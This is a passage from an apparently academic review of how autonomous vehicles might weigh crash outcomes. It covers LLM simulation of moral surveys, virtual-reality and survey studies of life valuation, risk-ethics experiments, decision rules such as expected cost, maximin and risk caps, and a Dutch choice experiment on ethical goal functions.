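A high correlation can hide the same problem. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings. But correlation doesn't measure the overall size of the gaps between ratings, so a model that doubled every gap would still correlate perfectly with the human ratings.

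*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure. In its tests, 45 models predicted the share of people who would choose each answer, across 20 datasets that included the Moral Machine. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than assuming all answers were equally popular. The best model scored 40.8. If people split 70 to 30 on a question, a score of 40 would mean predicting 82 to 18 or 58 to 42. In the voting system's formula, an 82% majority implies a difference in utility about 1.7 times as large as a 70% majority does.

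Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions when most people agreed but worsened them when people were divided. Surveys are most useful in the divided cases, because it is easy to guess without one that most people would save a human over a cat. Contrary to Takemoto's result, longer reasoning didn't improve the scores, perhaps because predicting how a population divides is a different task from making the choices oneself.

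Language models also do poorly at representing particular groups. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) told three older models to answer as, for example, a woman, a religious person or a progressive, and compared the answers with those of matching Moral Machine respondents. Conservative and progressive respondents had answered almost alike. GPT-4o's answers differed far more between the two roles, and as a progressive it reversed the usual preference for saving people of higher status. Someone who used these answers to set costs for different groups would have found a political conflict that hardly exists among the human respondents.

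Simulated answers, like those in human surveys, depend on how a question is worded. According to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), they also depend on the assigned persona, the order of the options and the response format. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which studied healthcare decisions, found that models could reliably simulate some stages of people's moral thinking but deviated systematically on the decisions with real consequences.

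Researchers might still use language models to prepare a survey, for instance by testing thousands of questions on them to find those worth asking people. Replacing respondents with models is harder to justify. The Moral Machine results have been public since 2018, and for most models nobody outside the developer can check whether the training data included them. No comparable human dataset exists for questions such as how many needless stops are as bad as one missed pedestrian, so researchers would have to ask people to find out whether a model's answer was right.

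## Relative values of lives from a driving simulator and a Swedish survey

A decision rule for crashes needs a number for each kind of victim, which the Moral Machine's published averages don't provide. Researchers at Osnabrück University in Germany had people steer a virtual car towards one of two obstacles and used the participants' choices to calculate a value for each obstacle. Economists asked a representative sample of Swedes when a car should sacrifice its passengers to save pedestrians, and estimated the rate at which respondents would trade passengers' lives for pedestrians' lives.

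### One value per obstacle

In a 2017 headset study, Sütfeld and colleagues had 105 people drive a virtual car along a suburban road. Two obstacles appeared out of the fog, one in each lane, and participants used the arrow keys to choose which one to hit. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, single people and groups. In some trials, the researchers left one lane empty as a check. Participants had four seconds to decide in one block of nine trials and one second in another. After excluding four people, the researchers pooled the remaining 909 choices for each time limit.

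Their main model gives every obstacle a single value, ω, and uses the same formula as Kim and colleagues' Moral Machine model:

P(drive in the left lane) = 1 / (1 + e^(−X)), where X = ω(right) − ω(left) + lane terms

The more valuable the obstacle on the right, the more likely the driver is to go left. The lane terms account for any tendency to prefer one side or stay in the current lane. When drivers had four seconds to decide, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12. Under the model, this difference of 0.64 means drivers would save the boy about 65% of the time.

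The model correctly predicted 91.6% of choices it had not been fitted to. A more flexible model, with a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs, predicted only 89.3%, because it had only about six trials per pair to learn from. This suggests that a single scale can summarise people's choices.

However, many of those choices were easy to predict because they set a person against an animal or an object. A third model with only five values (for an empty lane, objects, animals, people and groups) was almost as accurate, at 91.2%. The study therefore gives good support for valuing people above animals but little for valuing a boy above a man. It also had little data on individual people. The single-scale model valued men slightly above women, yet participants sacrificed the man in four of the five trials that set a man against a woman. A carmaker in Germany might lose nothing by treating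 all people alike, since the government's ethics commission rejected weighing people by age or sex.

The values also can't serve directly as costs. The formula uses only the difference between two values, so adding 10 to all of them would leave every prediction unchanged. But it would change the decisions of a car that weighs risks. Suppose that the car can take a 50% risk of hitting the man or a 40% risk of hitting the boy:

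- With the published values, the expected costs are 0.5 × 2.12 = 1.06 for the man and 0.4 × 2.76 = 1.10 for the boy, so the car steers towards the man.
- With 10 added to each value, they are 6.06 and 5.10, so the car steers towards the boy.

Hardly anyone deliberately hits a person when the other lane is free, so the estimated gap between a person and an empty lane depends largely on how often participants pressed the wrong key, which has nothing to do with how bad they think a death is. This is a problem for measuring each value from that of the empty lane, which is the natural solution because hitting nobody should have a cost of zero.

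### The effect of time pressure

Participants made far more mistakes when they had one second to decide instead of four. In trials with an empty lane, they hit the only obstacle 12.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% when they had four seconds. The single-scale model's accuracy fell to 80.8%, and the range of its values halved.

Sütfeld and colleagues couldn't tell whether people's judgements had become less clear-cut or whether mistakes explained the whole change. A rough calculation suggests that mistakes could explain most of it. In the formula, an error rate of 2.8% corresponds to a gap of 3.5 between two values, and an error rate of 12.0% to a gap of 2.0. If all the gaps had shrunk by the same proportion, a car choosing between outcomes known with certainty would behave the same with either set of values.

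Drivers showed a small tendency to stay in their current lane, but only in the slower trials. The tendency implies that they would stay about 62% of the time when the two obstacles were equally valued.

The researchers take the inconsistency under pressure as an argument for letting software decide. In a commentary on the study, the philosopher Geoff Keeling (2017) instead concluded that people designing a car's software have no reason to copy the snap judgements of people in the middle of a crash, because the designers are not in one. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) answered in *Response* that the results at the two speeds were similar in kind and that participants agreed closely when they had four seconds. They also see the values only as a starting point. Each number has a plain meaning, so engineers can change it or remove a factor, such as age, that the law forbids.

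Agreement among participants doesn't fully answer Keeling's objection, since people can agree on a hasty judgement. The Osnabrück group next ran a better test by giving participants unlimited time.

### Virtual reality compared with text

*How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) compared headset scenes with simpler ways of asking the same questions. In one experiment, 85 people chose between obstacles shown both as a realistic scene and as text. About half wore a headset and had roughly four seconds to choose, while the others sat at an ordinary screen with no time limit. In another, 93 people wore the headset throughout and had either about four seconds or 1.2 to 1.6 seconds.

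In every condition, participants saved children about 90% of the time, elderly people about 10% and women about 60%. The researchers conclude that virtual reality and text measure much the same thing, so cheap surveys are usually good enough. Very short deadlines weakened the preferences about age, but a deadline of about four seconds had no clear effect. Even without a deadline, people made 72 to 82% of their choices within the time that the headset group had.

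This is more reassuring about the choices than about the values. In the second experiment, showing an elderly person in a realistic scene instead of text raised that person's value by 4.6, a large change compared with the overall reduction of 6.9 for being old. The word "elderly" may have drawn attention to age, or the figure in the headset may have looked younger than intended. Participants could keep saving the younger person even if the estimated difference in value between the two changed a great deal. The comparison of headset and screen was also too imprecise to rule out sizeable effects on the value of children.

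Results from other dilemmas differ more between virtual reality and text. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers. In one study it covers, 95% of choices in headset versions of trolley dilemmas sacrificed one person to save several, compared with 76% in text. The gap was wider in a study of the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to stop the tram is to push someone in front of it. In virtual reality, 70% pushed, while 20% of those who read a description found pushing acceptable. Choices about steering between two lanes may depend less on the format because they involve no such personal violence.

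Format also affected judgements of ordinary traffic situations. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, asked 457 professional ethicists to rate a driver's conduct from 1 to 10. In one story, a parent taking a child to school either stops at a yellow light or speeds up, and the trip ends on time or in a minor collision. Some ethicists read the stories and others watched them as video clips. A harmless outcome raised the average rating by about 2 points in the text but by only 0.1 in the video, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Obeying the traffic rule raised the rating by 1.7 points in the video but, strangely, lowered it by 1.4 in the text.

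The researchers suggest that readers may have imagined circumstances that excused the violation. Someone using these ratings to set a cost for minor collisions would set a substantial cost from the readers' ratings and almost none from the viewers'. The agreement between formats in life-and-death choices may not extend to the everyday decisions that make up most driving.

### Groups, sidewalks and the driver's own life

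If each person has a fixed value, two people should count twice as much as one. Another Osnabrück experiment tested choices between groups. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) and *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) both report its results. The 189 participants had four seconds to choose a lane, and all the adults on the road were men of similar appearance.

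Participants hit one man rather than a group of two, four or six in 95.4% of trials. The size of the group made almost no difference. Seven of the 189 participants steered into the group of two, 12 into the group of four and seven into the group of six. A model with a fixed value per person can't reproduce this, because if a difference of one man produces seven errors, a difference of three should produce almost none. Participants seem to have followed a rule of saving the larger group and occasionally pressed the wrong key, so their choices don't show how much worse they considered four deaths than two.

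The adult's posture also affected participants' choices. About 90% saved a child over a standing adult, but only 79% did so when the adult was kneeling. The researchers had included the kneeling man partly to check that participants were responding to age, not height. The result suggests that people also considered how badly the car would injure someone in that position. A single value for "adult" doesn't capture this, although a car could account for it by estimating the injury separately.

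The sidewalk had a smaller effect than expected. When two men stood on the road and one on the sidewalk, 85% of participants drove onto the sidewalk. When three or more stood on the road, about 92% did. Participants did not have to consider whether the people on the road were there through their own carelessness.

Participants' choices varied most when they could save a group only by driving into a chasm. About half (52%) sacrificed themselves to save two people, and about 70% did so to save five or more. The share stopped rising between four and five people, which Faulhaber and colleagues describe as a switch, although about half the participants were already willing to die for two. Across the different group sizes, 39% sacrificed themselves every time, 20% never did, 17% changed their choice once the group was large enough, and 24% fitted no clear pattern, so a single number for the driver's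 life would misrepresent most of them.

It is also unclear whether participants expected the collisions to be fatal. The car travelled at 36 km/h and the screen went black before each collision. Some participants said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone, and one had driven into the group because they expected injuries instead of deaths. No real lives were at risk, so the high rate of self-sacrifice may be weak evidence of how actual drivers would behave.

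### Trading passengers for pedestrians in Sweden

Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024), in *Should it stay, or swerve?*, used a survey instead of a simulator and had a far broader sample. In spring 2017, they invited 2,500 members of a Swedish online panel, chosen to match the population by sex, age and education. The 1,317 people who answered had an average age of 49 and made 12,815 choices in total.

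Respondents read that a huge rock had fallen in front of a self-driving car. If the car continues forward, it hits the rock and everyone inside dies. If it swerves left, it kills everyone on a pedestrian crossing. Each person made ten choices about how to program the car, with one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians. The researchers asked respondents to judge as impartial spectators and randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

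- adults crossing legally
- adults crossing on a red light
- ten-year-old children crossing legally

The passengers were always adults. Respondents saved the pedestrians in 78% of choices when the pedestrians were adults crossing legally, 61% when they were crossing on red, and 89% when they were children.

These percentages mix a preference for pedestrians with a preference for saving more people. To separate them, Habla and colleagues modelled how acceptable each option is to a respondent:

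U(continue) = β0 + β1 × passengers killed

U(swerve) = β2 × pedestrians killed

The difference between the two determines the probability of choosing to continue, as in the Osnabrück model. Here β1 and β2 are negative, because each death makes an option less acceptable, and β0 is any preference for continuing that doesn't depend on the number of deaths.

The method is called a random parameter logit. Like Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model, it lets the coefficients vary between respondents and estimates their averages and spread. Habla and colleagues restricted β1 and β2 to a range from zero to twice their average, so that no respondent's coefficients could imply a preference for more deaths.

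### From the estimates to the car's choice

Dividing each estimate by β1 turns it into a cost measured in adult passengers. The table gives the published averages and the resulting costs. Moving β0 to the other side of the comparison makes it a fixed cost of swerving.

| | Adults crossing legally | Adults crossing on red | Children crossing legally |
|---|---|---|---|
| β1, each passenger killed | −1.87 | −1.68 | −1.32 |
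| β2, each pedestrian killed | −1.97 | −1.45 | −1.91 |
| β0, preference for continuing | 6.21 | 2.53 | 5.93 |
| **Cost of each passenger** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Cost of each pedestrian** | 1.05 | 0.86 | 1.45 |
| **Fixed cost of swerving** | 3.33 | 1.50 | 4.49 |

With the fixed cost excluded, the average respondent values an adult pedestrian crossing legally almost the same as a passenger. An adult crossing on red counts for somewhat less, and a child counts for nearly one and a half passengers.

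Suppose that the car carries three passengers and one pedestrian is on the crossing. Continuing costs 3. Swerving costs:

- for an adult crossing legally, 3.33 + 1.05 = 4.38
- for an adult crossing on red, 1.50 + 0.86 = 2.36
- for a child, 4.49 + 1.45 = 5.94

The car therefore kills its three passengers to save the child or the law-abiding adult, but swerves and kills the adult who crossed on red. If an engineer left out the fixed cost, the car would swerve in all three cases. Most of the effect of crossing on red also comes from the fixed cost. The violation lowers the cost per pedestrian by about a fifth, but nearly halves the total cost of killing one.

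These figures are less precise than they look. The total of 5.94 for a child means it would take six passengers to outweigh one child, but the survey never showed more than five. The cost per child also depends on the statistical model. Habla and colleagues fitted a simpler version in which everyone has the same coefficients, and its estimates imply a cost of 1.06 passengers per child instead of 1.45. The simpler version fits the data much worse, so 1.45 is the better estimate, but 1.06 is well outside the published margin of error of 1.23 to 1.66.

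Many respondents revealed little about how they trade one life for another. With adults crossing legally, 53% always saved the pedestrians and 8% always saved the passengers, however many people were in each group. Only 24% saved the larger group every time they could. The estimate that one pedestrian is worth 1.05 passengers therefore depends heavily on the minority who changed their answers, and on the model's assumptions about everyone else. The average respondent would sacrifice four passengers but not five for one pedestrian, but this average describes the population poorly because most people always gave the same answer.

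### What the fixed cost stands for

Habla and colleagues call the fixed cost "aversion to swerve", but they acknowledge it could also reflect a wish to protect pedestrians. Respondents may feel, for example, that passengers bear some responsibility because nobody would be in danger if the car weren't there. The survey can't separate these explanations, because swerving always killed the pedestrians and continuing always killed the passengers.

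The difference matters when the positions change. Suppose one adult is legally crossing the road straight ahead, and the car can avoid that person only by swerving into a rock and killing its three passengers.

- **If the fixed cost is for swerving,** continuing costs 1.05 and swerving costs 3 + 3.33 = 6.33. The car continues and kills the pedestrian.
- **If the fixed cost is for killing pedestrians,** continuing costs 1.05 + 3.33 = 4.38 and swerving costs 3. The car swerves and kills the passengers.

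The same survey answers thus support opposite decisions, but the estimates favour the second reading. The manoeuvre was identical in all three versions, yet the fixed cost was three times as high for children as for adults crossing on red. A dislike of changing direction shouldn't depend so much on who is on the crossing. The tendency to stay in lane was also weak in the first Osnabrück study and in the Moral Machine. But Moral Machine respondents had only a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers, so the question remains open. A survey that put the pedestrians straight ahead in half the dilemmas could answer it.

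If the fixed cost does protect pedestrians, one value per victim isn't enough. The first adult on the crossing counts as 4.38 passengers and each additional adult as 1.05. A cost table could include both values, but the survey doesn't show how to apply them when a death is only possible. Suppose swerving carries a 5% risk of killing one pedestrian. If the fixed cost of 3.33 is multiplied by that risk, swerving has a total cost of 0.05 × 4.38 = 0.22, and the car swerves to save a single passenger. If the fixed cost applies in full whenever a pedestrian is in danger, the total is 3.33 + 0.05 × 1.05 = 3.38, and the car doesn't swerve even to save three passengers.

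## Judgements about risk instead of certain death

Multiplying the cost of a death by its probability assumes that a 10% risk of killing someone is exactly a tenth as bad as killing them. The Moral Machine and the Swedish survey can't test this assumption, because every outcome in them was certain. Krügel and Uhl (2024) illustrate the difficulty in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible will prefer one certain death to two, but it is less clear whether they should prefer a one-in-two risk of one death to a one-in-three risk of two. An expected-cost rule chooses the first risk, because the expected numbers of deaths are 0.5 and 0.67, even though the second is more likely to leave everyone alive.

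### Five people with a chance of escaping

The simplest test adds probabilities to the trolley problem. *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) reports three online studies that did this. The 1,011 participants lived in the United States, and each judged a single dilemma. Krügel's dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), gives the percentages.

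When the tram was certain to kill five people unless it changed tracks, 92% of participants would have diverted it and killed one. The share fell gradually as the researchers raised the five people's chance of escaping. When that chance reached 80%, 49% would have diverted the tram. At that point, the expected number of deaths is one either way (5 × 0.2), so one would expect an even split under an expected-cost rule.

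The even split doesn't show that individual participants multiplied the number of people by their risk. Some may have changed their answer as soon as the five had a reasonable chance of surviving, while others might never have changed it. Each person judged only one dilemma, so the studies can't show which explanation is right. But the answers count against a rule that protects whoever is in the greatest danger, because nearly half the participants would have killed one person for certain to spare five people a 20% risk of death.

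Another of the studies used an empty self-driving car that had to endanger either five road workers or one. The single worker's risk was always 1%, and the group's was between 0.2% and 1%. The answers were almost the same as in the tram dilemmas, although the risks were 100 times smaller. People seem to have compared the two risks with each other and paid little attention to their absolute size. The choice under an expected-cost rule also depends on the relative size of the risks.

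### Placing a car between two others

A car also distributes risk when no crash is imminent. If it drives between two others, moving left makes the people on the right safer and those on the left less safe. Krügel and Uhl cite a Google patent for a car that would keep farther from a truck on one side even if this brought it closer to a small car on the other.

In a December 2021 study, 1,807 Germans used a slider with 99 steps to position a yellow self-driving car between two other road users on a screen. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and the yellow car could hit only one of its neighbours. Red bars showed the probability of hitting each one. The total probability was lowest in the middle and grew exponentially towards either side. Each participant judged one of 29 situations, which differed in the number of people in the neighbouring cars. In some, participants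 imagined riding in the yellow car, and in others a cyclist replaced the car on the right.

A participant who wanted only to avoid collisions would leave the yellow car in the middle. A participant who wanted to protect the person at greatest risk would also leave it there, because moving an empty car off centre increases the danger to everyone in the car it approaches. A participant who considered only how many people a collision would kill would put the yellow car right beside the emptier car, nearly 50 steps from the middle.

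The average was between these positions but much closer to the middle. With one person in each neighbouring car, participants put the empty yellow car almost exactly halfway. For each additional person on one side, they moved it about 2.2 steps away from the fuller car, so they moved it about 9 steps when one car held five people and the other held one.

The right shift depends on how quickly the probability of a collision falls with distance. Expected deaths are lowest when the number of people in each car times the probability of hitting it is the same on both sides, so a car with five people should be a fifth as likely to be hit as a car with one. The participants' average shift of 9 steps achieves this if the probability halves with every seven or eight steps of distance. It is too large if the probability halves faster and too small if it halves more slowly. The article describes the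 curve only as exponential and doesn't give its steepness, so we can conclude from the average that participants considered both probability and severity, but not that they multiplied them.

People also disagreed widely. Based on the published regression, the number of passengers explains only about 2% of the variation in where people put the empty car, and individual positions had a standard deviation of about 19 steps around the trend. Some of this variation is imprecision. In a follow-up, Krügel and Uhl asked 51 people to mark the safest position for themselves, which was the middle. Their answers averaged exactly the middle, but had a standard deviation of about 12 steps.

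Road habits may have influenced the answers too. In the article's preprint, Krügel and Uhl (2022) report that participants moved the empty car about 4 steps less when the fuller car was on the right. They suggest that German drivers may have been thinking of the emergency lane, which must be kept free between the far left lane and the others in a traffic jam. According to the preprint, only 1,807 of 4,104 people answered both comprehension questions correctly and could take part. The survey company matched the sample to the population by age, gender and state, but the results describe people who understood fairly complicated instructions.

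#### Accepting risk for others

Participants who imagined riding in the yellow car also moved it away from the fuller car, by about 6 steps when that car held five people and the other held one. The difference from the shift they chose for an empty yellow car was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would not prove selfishness, because a passenger adds one death to a collision on either side. The choice is then between six deaths and two instead of five and one, which justifies a smaller shift. Krügel and Uhl also found no significant difference when they compared situations with equal numbers of deaths.

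Krügel and Uhl contrast this with a 2016 finding that people approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians but would rather own a car that protects them. The contrast may be real, but the sacrifice was small because the collision probability was tiny and rose slowly near the middle, and nobody was actually in the car. Krügel and Uhl themselves propose repeating the study with participants who lose money if their car crashes.

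Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.088). Since every collision was fatal, the cyclist's greater vulnerability couldn't justify the extra room. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025), a later study of almost 11,000 people in eight countries, found no such preference for cyclists in any country. In all eight, the vast majority of participants did not simply minimise the probability of an accident.

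### The driver's risk against the pedestrians'

People may judge larger risks to themselves differently. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked Americans to program a car in which they were the driver. Five pedestrians appeared in a tunnel, and the car could either hit them or swerve into the wall. Each option had a stated chance of serious injury, including death.

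In the first experiment, 94 people chose between hitting the wall and hitting the pedestrians at five levels of risk, from 10% to 90%. The risk was always the same for the driver and each pedestrian. Most people chose the wall, but they did so less often as the risk rose. The effect was small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). An expected-cost rule can't reproduce it. At 10% risk, hitting the wall causes 0.1 expected injuries and hitting the pedestrians causes 0.5. At 90%, the figures are 0.9 and 4.5. Hitting the pedestrians is five times as harmful in both cases, so the rule would make the same choice.

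Raising or lowering both risks together made little difference to people judging risks to road workers, who were strangers to them, but it mattered to people who imagined being the driver. Those people may have been willing to accept a modest risk to themselves for others, but not a near-certain injury. The experiments also differed in other ways, so a direct comparison would have to put bystanders and drivers in the same dilemma.

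Another experiment, with 276 people, set the driver's and the pedestrians' risks independently at 10%, 50% or 90%. Participants were more likely to save the pedestrians when the pedestrians' risk was high and the driver's was low. The driver's risk had a slightly larger effect, explaining 33% of the variation that remained after removing the other effects and stable differences between people, compared with 28% for the pedestrians' risk. When the driver's risk was low, participants tended to choose the wall whatever the risk to the pedestrians.

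De Melo and colleagues then asked 111 people how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before the car should choose the wall. When the driver's risk is 90%, someone who counts every injury equally would answer 18%, a fifth of the driver's risk, while someone who counts the driver's injury as much as those of all five pedestrians together would answer 90%. The average answer rose with the driver's risk but always stayed below it, so on average, participants valued their own safety less than that of the five pedestrians together. But participants could choose always to hit the wall or always to hit the pedestrians, and the researchers counted these answers as 0% and 100%, so the average includes people who refused to weigh the risks.

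In the last experiment, 200 people received invented figures about how earlier participants had chosen. One group read that 55 to 85% had chosen the wall, depending on the pedestrians' risk, and the other read that 5 to 35% had. The group that read the higher figures chose the wall more often. This effect was about as large as that of raising the pedestrians' risk from 10% to 90%. Publishing the results of one cost survey could therefore change the answers to the next.

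#### Staying in the lane

Some people also want the car to stay in its lane when swerving would be less risky. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments with 1,638 people. The car could brake in its lane, where it might hit a pedestrian, or swerve, where it might hit a bystander on the sidewalk. According to a summary by the transport website Mobility Lab, only 66% wanted the self-driving car to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was higher, and about 70% wanted it to stay in its lane when the bystander's risk was unknown.

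The potential victims were pedestrians in both cases, so a wish to favour pedestrians over passengers can't explain the preference, though it might explain the Swedish survey's result. People may instead wish to protect uninvolved bystanders. Meder and colleagues also found that learning of a bad outcome changed people's opinion of staying in the lane less than their opinion of swerving. A carmaker worried about blame would therefore have a reason to make braking in the lane the default, even when it doesn't give the lowest expected cost.

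### One situation under three rules

What the car does depends on its decision rule as well as the costs. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, separates the moral value of each outcome from the rule for acting when the outcome is uncertain. The best-known such rule is to maximise expected value, which is the same as minimising expected cost.

Suppose a cyclist swerves around a pothole and the car behind cannot stop in time. The car can pass close to the cyclist, leave a medium gap, or go wide into the oncoming lane. The table gives invented probabilities of a serious injury. Every such injury has a cost of 100, whoever suffers it.

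| | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Expected cost | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 6% | 0% | 0% | 6 | 6% |
| Medium | 4% | 2% | 1% | 7 | 4% |
| Wide | 3% | 3% | 3% | 9 | 3% |

- **Lowest expected cost:** the car passes close, and the cyclist bears all the risk.
- **Lowest risk for the worst-off person:** the car goes wide. This adds 3 to the total cost to reduce the cyclist's risk from 6% to 3%.
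- **A cap of 5% on anyone's risk, then lowest expected cost:** the car can't pass close, so it leaves a medium gap.

The result also depends on the cap. A 3.5% cap allows only going wide, and a 2% cap rules out every option, so the rule needs a fallback for that case.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) built a cap of this kind into a working planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum acceptable risk, the car stays behind. The car may exceed the maximum only when no acceptable path exists, and the planner then considers only risk, not speed or comfort. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that societies already cap risk indirectly, for instance through speed limits.

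Below the cap, their planner adds up several measures of risk, each with an adjustable weight. They include the average risk and the difference in risk between people. Equality would be a poor rule by itself, because it would rank a 10% risk for everyone above the unequal but lower risks of the medium gap. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* combines similar measures.

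The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues also includes a maximin principle, which minimises the greatest possible harm regardless of its probability. This can lead to the opposite choice from minimising the worst-off person's risk. If a head-on collision would be more severe than hitting the cyclist, the maximin principle rules out both the medium gap and going wide, because each carries some chance of a head-on collision. The car would then pass close, leaving the cyclist with the highest risk in the table. A survey question about "protecting the worst-off" would have to specify whether that means minimising the greatest possible harm or minimising the worst-off person's risk.

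### Letting people choose the rule

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) propose a framework that accommodates several decision rules. They argue that a car can't deliberate about morality, so people have to decide how it should treat conflicting interests. In their Ethical Valence Theory, everyone near the car has a claim to safety. Each claim has a weight, called a valence, which might be higher for vulnerable road users. A decision rule, called a profile, resolves conflicts between the weighted claims.

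In ordinary driving, the valences would influence how much distance the car keeps from each person. The profiles apply when the car predicts that every available action will end in a collision. Evans and colleagues describe several:

- A utilitarian profile minimises the sum of everyone's expected harm, each multiplied by that person's valence.
- A profile based on the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice minimises the largest expected harm, as long as everyone else's stays below a danger threshold. The car must also obey traffic law and may not endanger people outside the situation, for example by driving onto the sidewalk.
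- An egalitarian profile multiplies each person's weighted harm by a measure of disparity, so that very unequal distributions count as much worse.
- A "risk-averse altruist" profile favours the person with the highest valence unless this puts the passenger in severe danger.

The altruist profile resembles the answers in the first experiment by de Melo and colleagues, where people became less willing to hit the wall as their own risk rose. An expected-cost rule with fixed weights can't express this, however carefully a survey measures the weights.

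The public could influence both the valences and the profile. Evans and colleagues want both to draw on research into what people find acceptable, but they don't want valences to measure popularity, as they think the Moral Machine arguably did. They suggest calibrating the weights on standard cases. Experts would specify the desired result for each case and then look for weights that produce it.

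The cyclist example shows a problem with this method. If the cyclist has a valence of 2 and everyone else a valence of 1, the weighted costs are 12 for passing close, 11 for a medium gap and 12 for going wide. The car leaves a medium gap, as it does with equal weights and a cap of 5%. Someone who saw only this decision couldn't tell whether the rule gives cyclists double weight or caps each person's risk at 5%.

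### Questions that would separate the rules

Swapping the risks of the cyclist and the passenger would distinguish between those two explanations. After the swap, passing close carries a 6% risk for the passenger and none for the cyclist. If the cyclist counts double, the weighted costs are 6 for passing close, 9 for a medium gap and 12 for going wide, so the car passes close. If the cap applies instead, the car still leaves a medium gap. A survey would need many such pairs, with each type of road user in each position.

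A survey would also have to vary how the risk is divided while keeping the total the same. Respondents could choose between a 6% risk for one person and a 2% risk for each of three people. An expected-cost rule with equal weights rates these options equally, while a rule that minimises the highest individual risk selects the three smaller risks. Researchers could then raise the three risks to 2.5%, 3% and so on, to measure how much extra total risk people would accept for a more equal division.

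To detect a cap, the survey would increase both one person's risk and the benefit to everyone else. People who apply a cap would refuse at the same level of risk however large the benefit, whereas people who weigh risk against benefit would accept more risk for a larger benefit. The survey would also have to ask what the car should do when every option exceeds the cap. To test multiplication, it could repeat a choice with both sides' risks at 1%, 10% and 90%, asking each version once with the respondent in the car and once with the respondent as a bystander.

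A single answer is compatible with several rules, so each respondent would have to answer a series of these questions, unlike in the studies by Krügel and Uhl. This makes the survey more demanding, and people may not apply one rule consistently.

If respondents follow different rules, averaging their weights would misrepresent some of them. For example, researchers who assume that everyone minimises expected cost might mistake a respondent who caps the passenger's risk at 5% for one who counts cyclists double. A car programmed with those weights would then expose its passenger to a 6% risk, which that respondent would not have allowed.

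## Weighing harm, law and responsibility: the Dutch choice experiment

To avoid a collision, a car may have to run a red light, and the person it endangers may have caused the danger or been pushed into the road. The Moral Machine and the Swedish survey included pedestrians who broke the law, but not cars that did. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) used a choice experiment to estimate how much weight people give such considerations relative to injuries. They recruited 89 people, mostly students, at a Dutch university and had them choose between possible actions of a self-driving car. The actions differed in six attributes.

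### The ethical goal function

The researchers wanted to build an ethical goal function, a formula that scores each available action so that the car can take the one with the highest score. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, give its simplest form as a weighted sum:

U(x) = Σ w(i) · u(i)(A(i)(x)), summed over the attributes i

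A(i)(x) is the level of attribute i, such as a minor injury, in situation x. The function u(i) turns this level into a number, and w(i) is the attribute's weight. Reversing the signs of the scores turns them into costs.

The formula belongs to Augmented Utilitarianism, a framework that Aliman and Kester proposed for AI systems in general in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019). Classical utilitarianism judges an action by its outcome. Aliman and Kester instead assign value to the whole transition from a starting state, through an action, to an outcome, as the members of a society experience it. They cite evidence that people care about how a result comes about as well as the result itself. The framework is a method for working out what a society should want a machine to do, given goals that the society chooses and can revise, and doesn't determine what is morally right. Reed Mobility's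 *Ethical Roads* (2023) describes a proposal to require self-driving cars to follow ethical goal functions.

Applied to a car's decision rule, the framework lets a cost depend on the starting situation s and the action a as well as the outcome s′:

expected cost of a = Σ c(s,a,s′) · P(s′|s,a), summed over the possible outcomes s′

Running a red light can then have a cost even if nobody gets hurt. The car still minimises expected cost, but someone has to fill in a larger table of costs.

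In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), Aliman and Kester suggest giving each member of society a personal utility function and then aggregating them. The Dutch experiment used the simpler method of fitting one set of weights to everyone's choices.

### Two actions and six attributes

Most of the attributes came from the earlier study by Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, in which 100 people rated the relevance of considerations from 1 to 5. When lives were at stake, physical harm scored highest, at 4.61, and social status lowest, at 1.86. The legality of the car's action scored 2.42 in those situations and 3.07 in ordinary driving. Participants could also propose missing attributes, and their proposals added environmental harm to the list. Vulnerability, such as a disability that makes it hard to get out of the way, scored higher than responsibility,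 age or legality in both types of situation, but the choice experiment left it out.

Each of the six attributes had four levels. One attribute, "fair innings", was based on the idea that everyone should have the chance to live a full life, and its levels were age groups. Participants completed 24 tasks drawn at random from a set of 30. Each task described two actions in a text table and offered a third option, in which the car takes no action. Reading twelve descriptions per task is mentally demanding, but the researchers thought text was the clearest way to present six attributes together.

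In 18 of the 30 tasks, both actions caused a minor injury or none. In the other 12, both caused a severe injury or a death.

The no-action option had no attributes, so participants weren't told who would get hurt if the car did nothing. They chose it only 3.4% of the time. This suggests they were willing to answer, but it doesn't show whether they wanted the car to stay on course.

### From choices to weights

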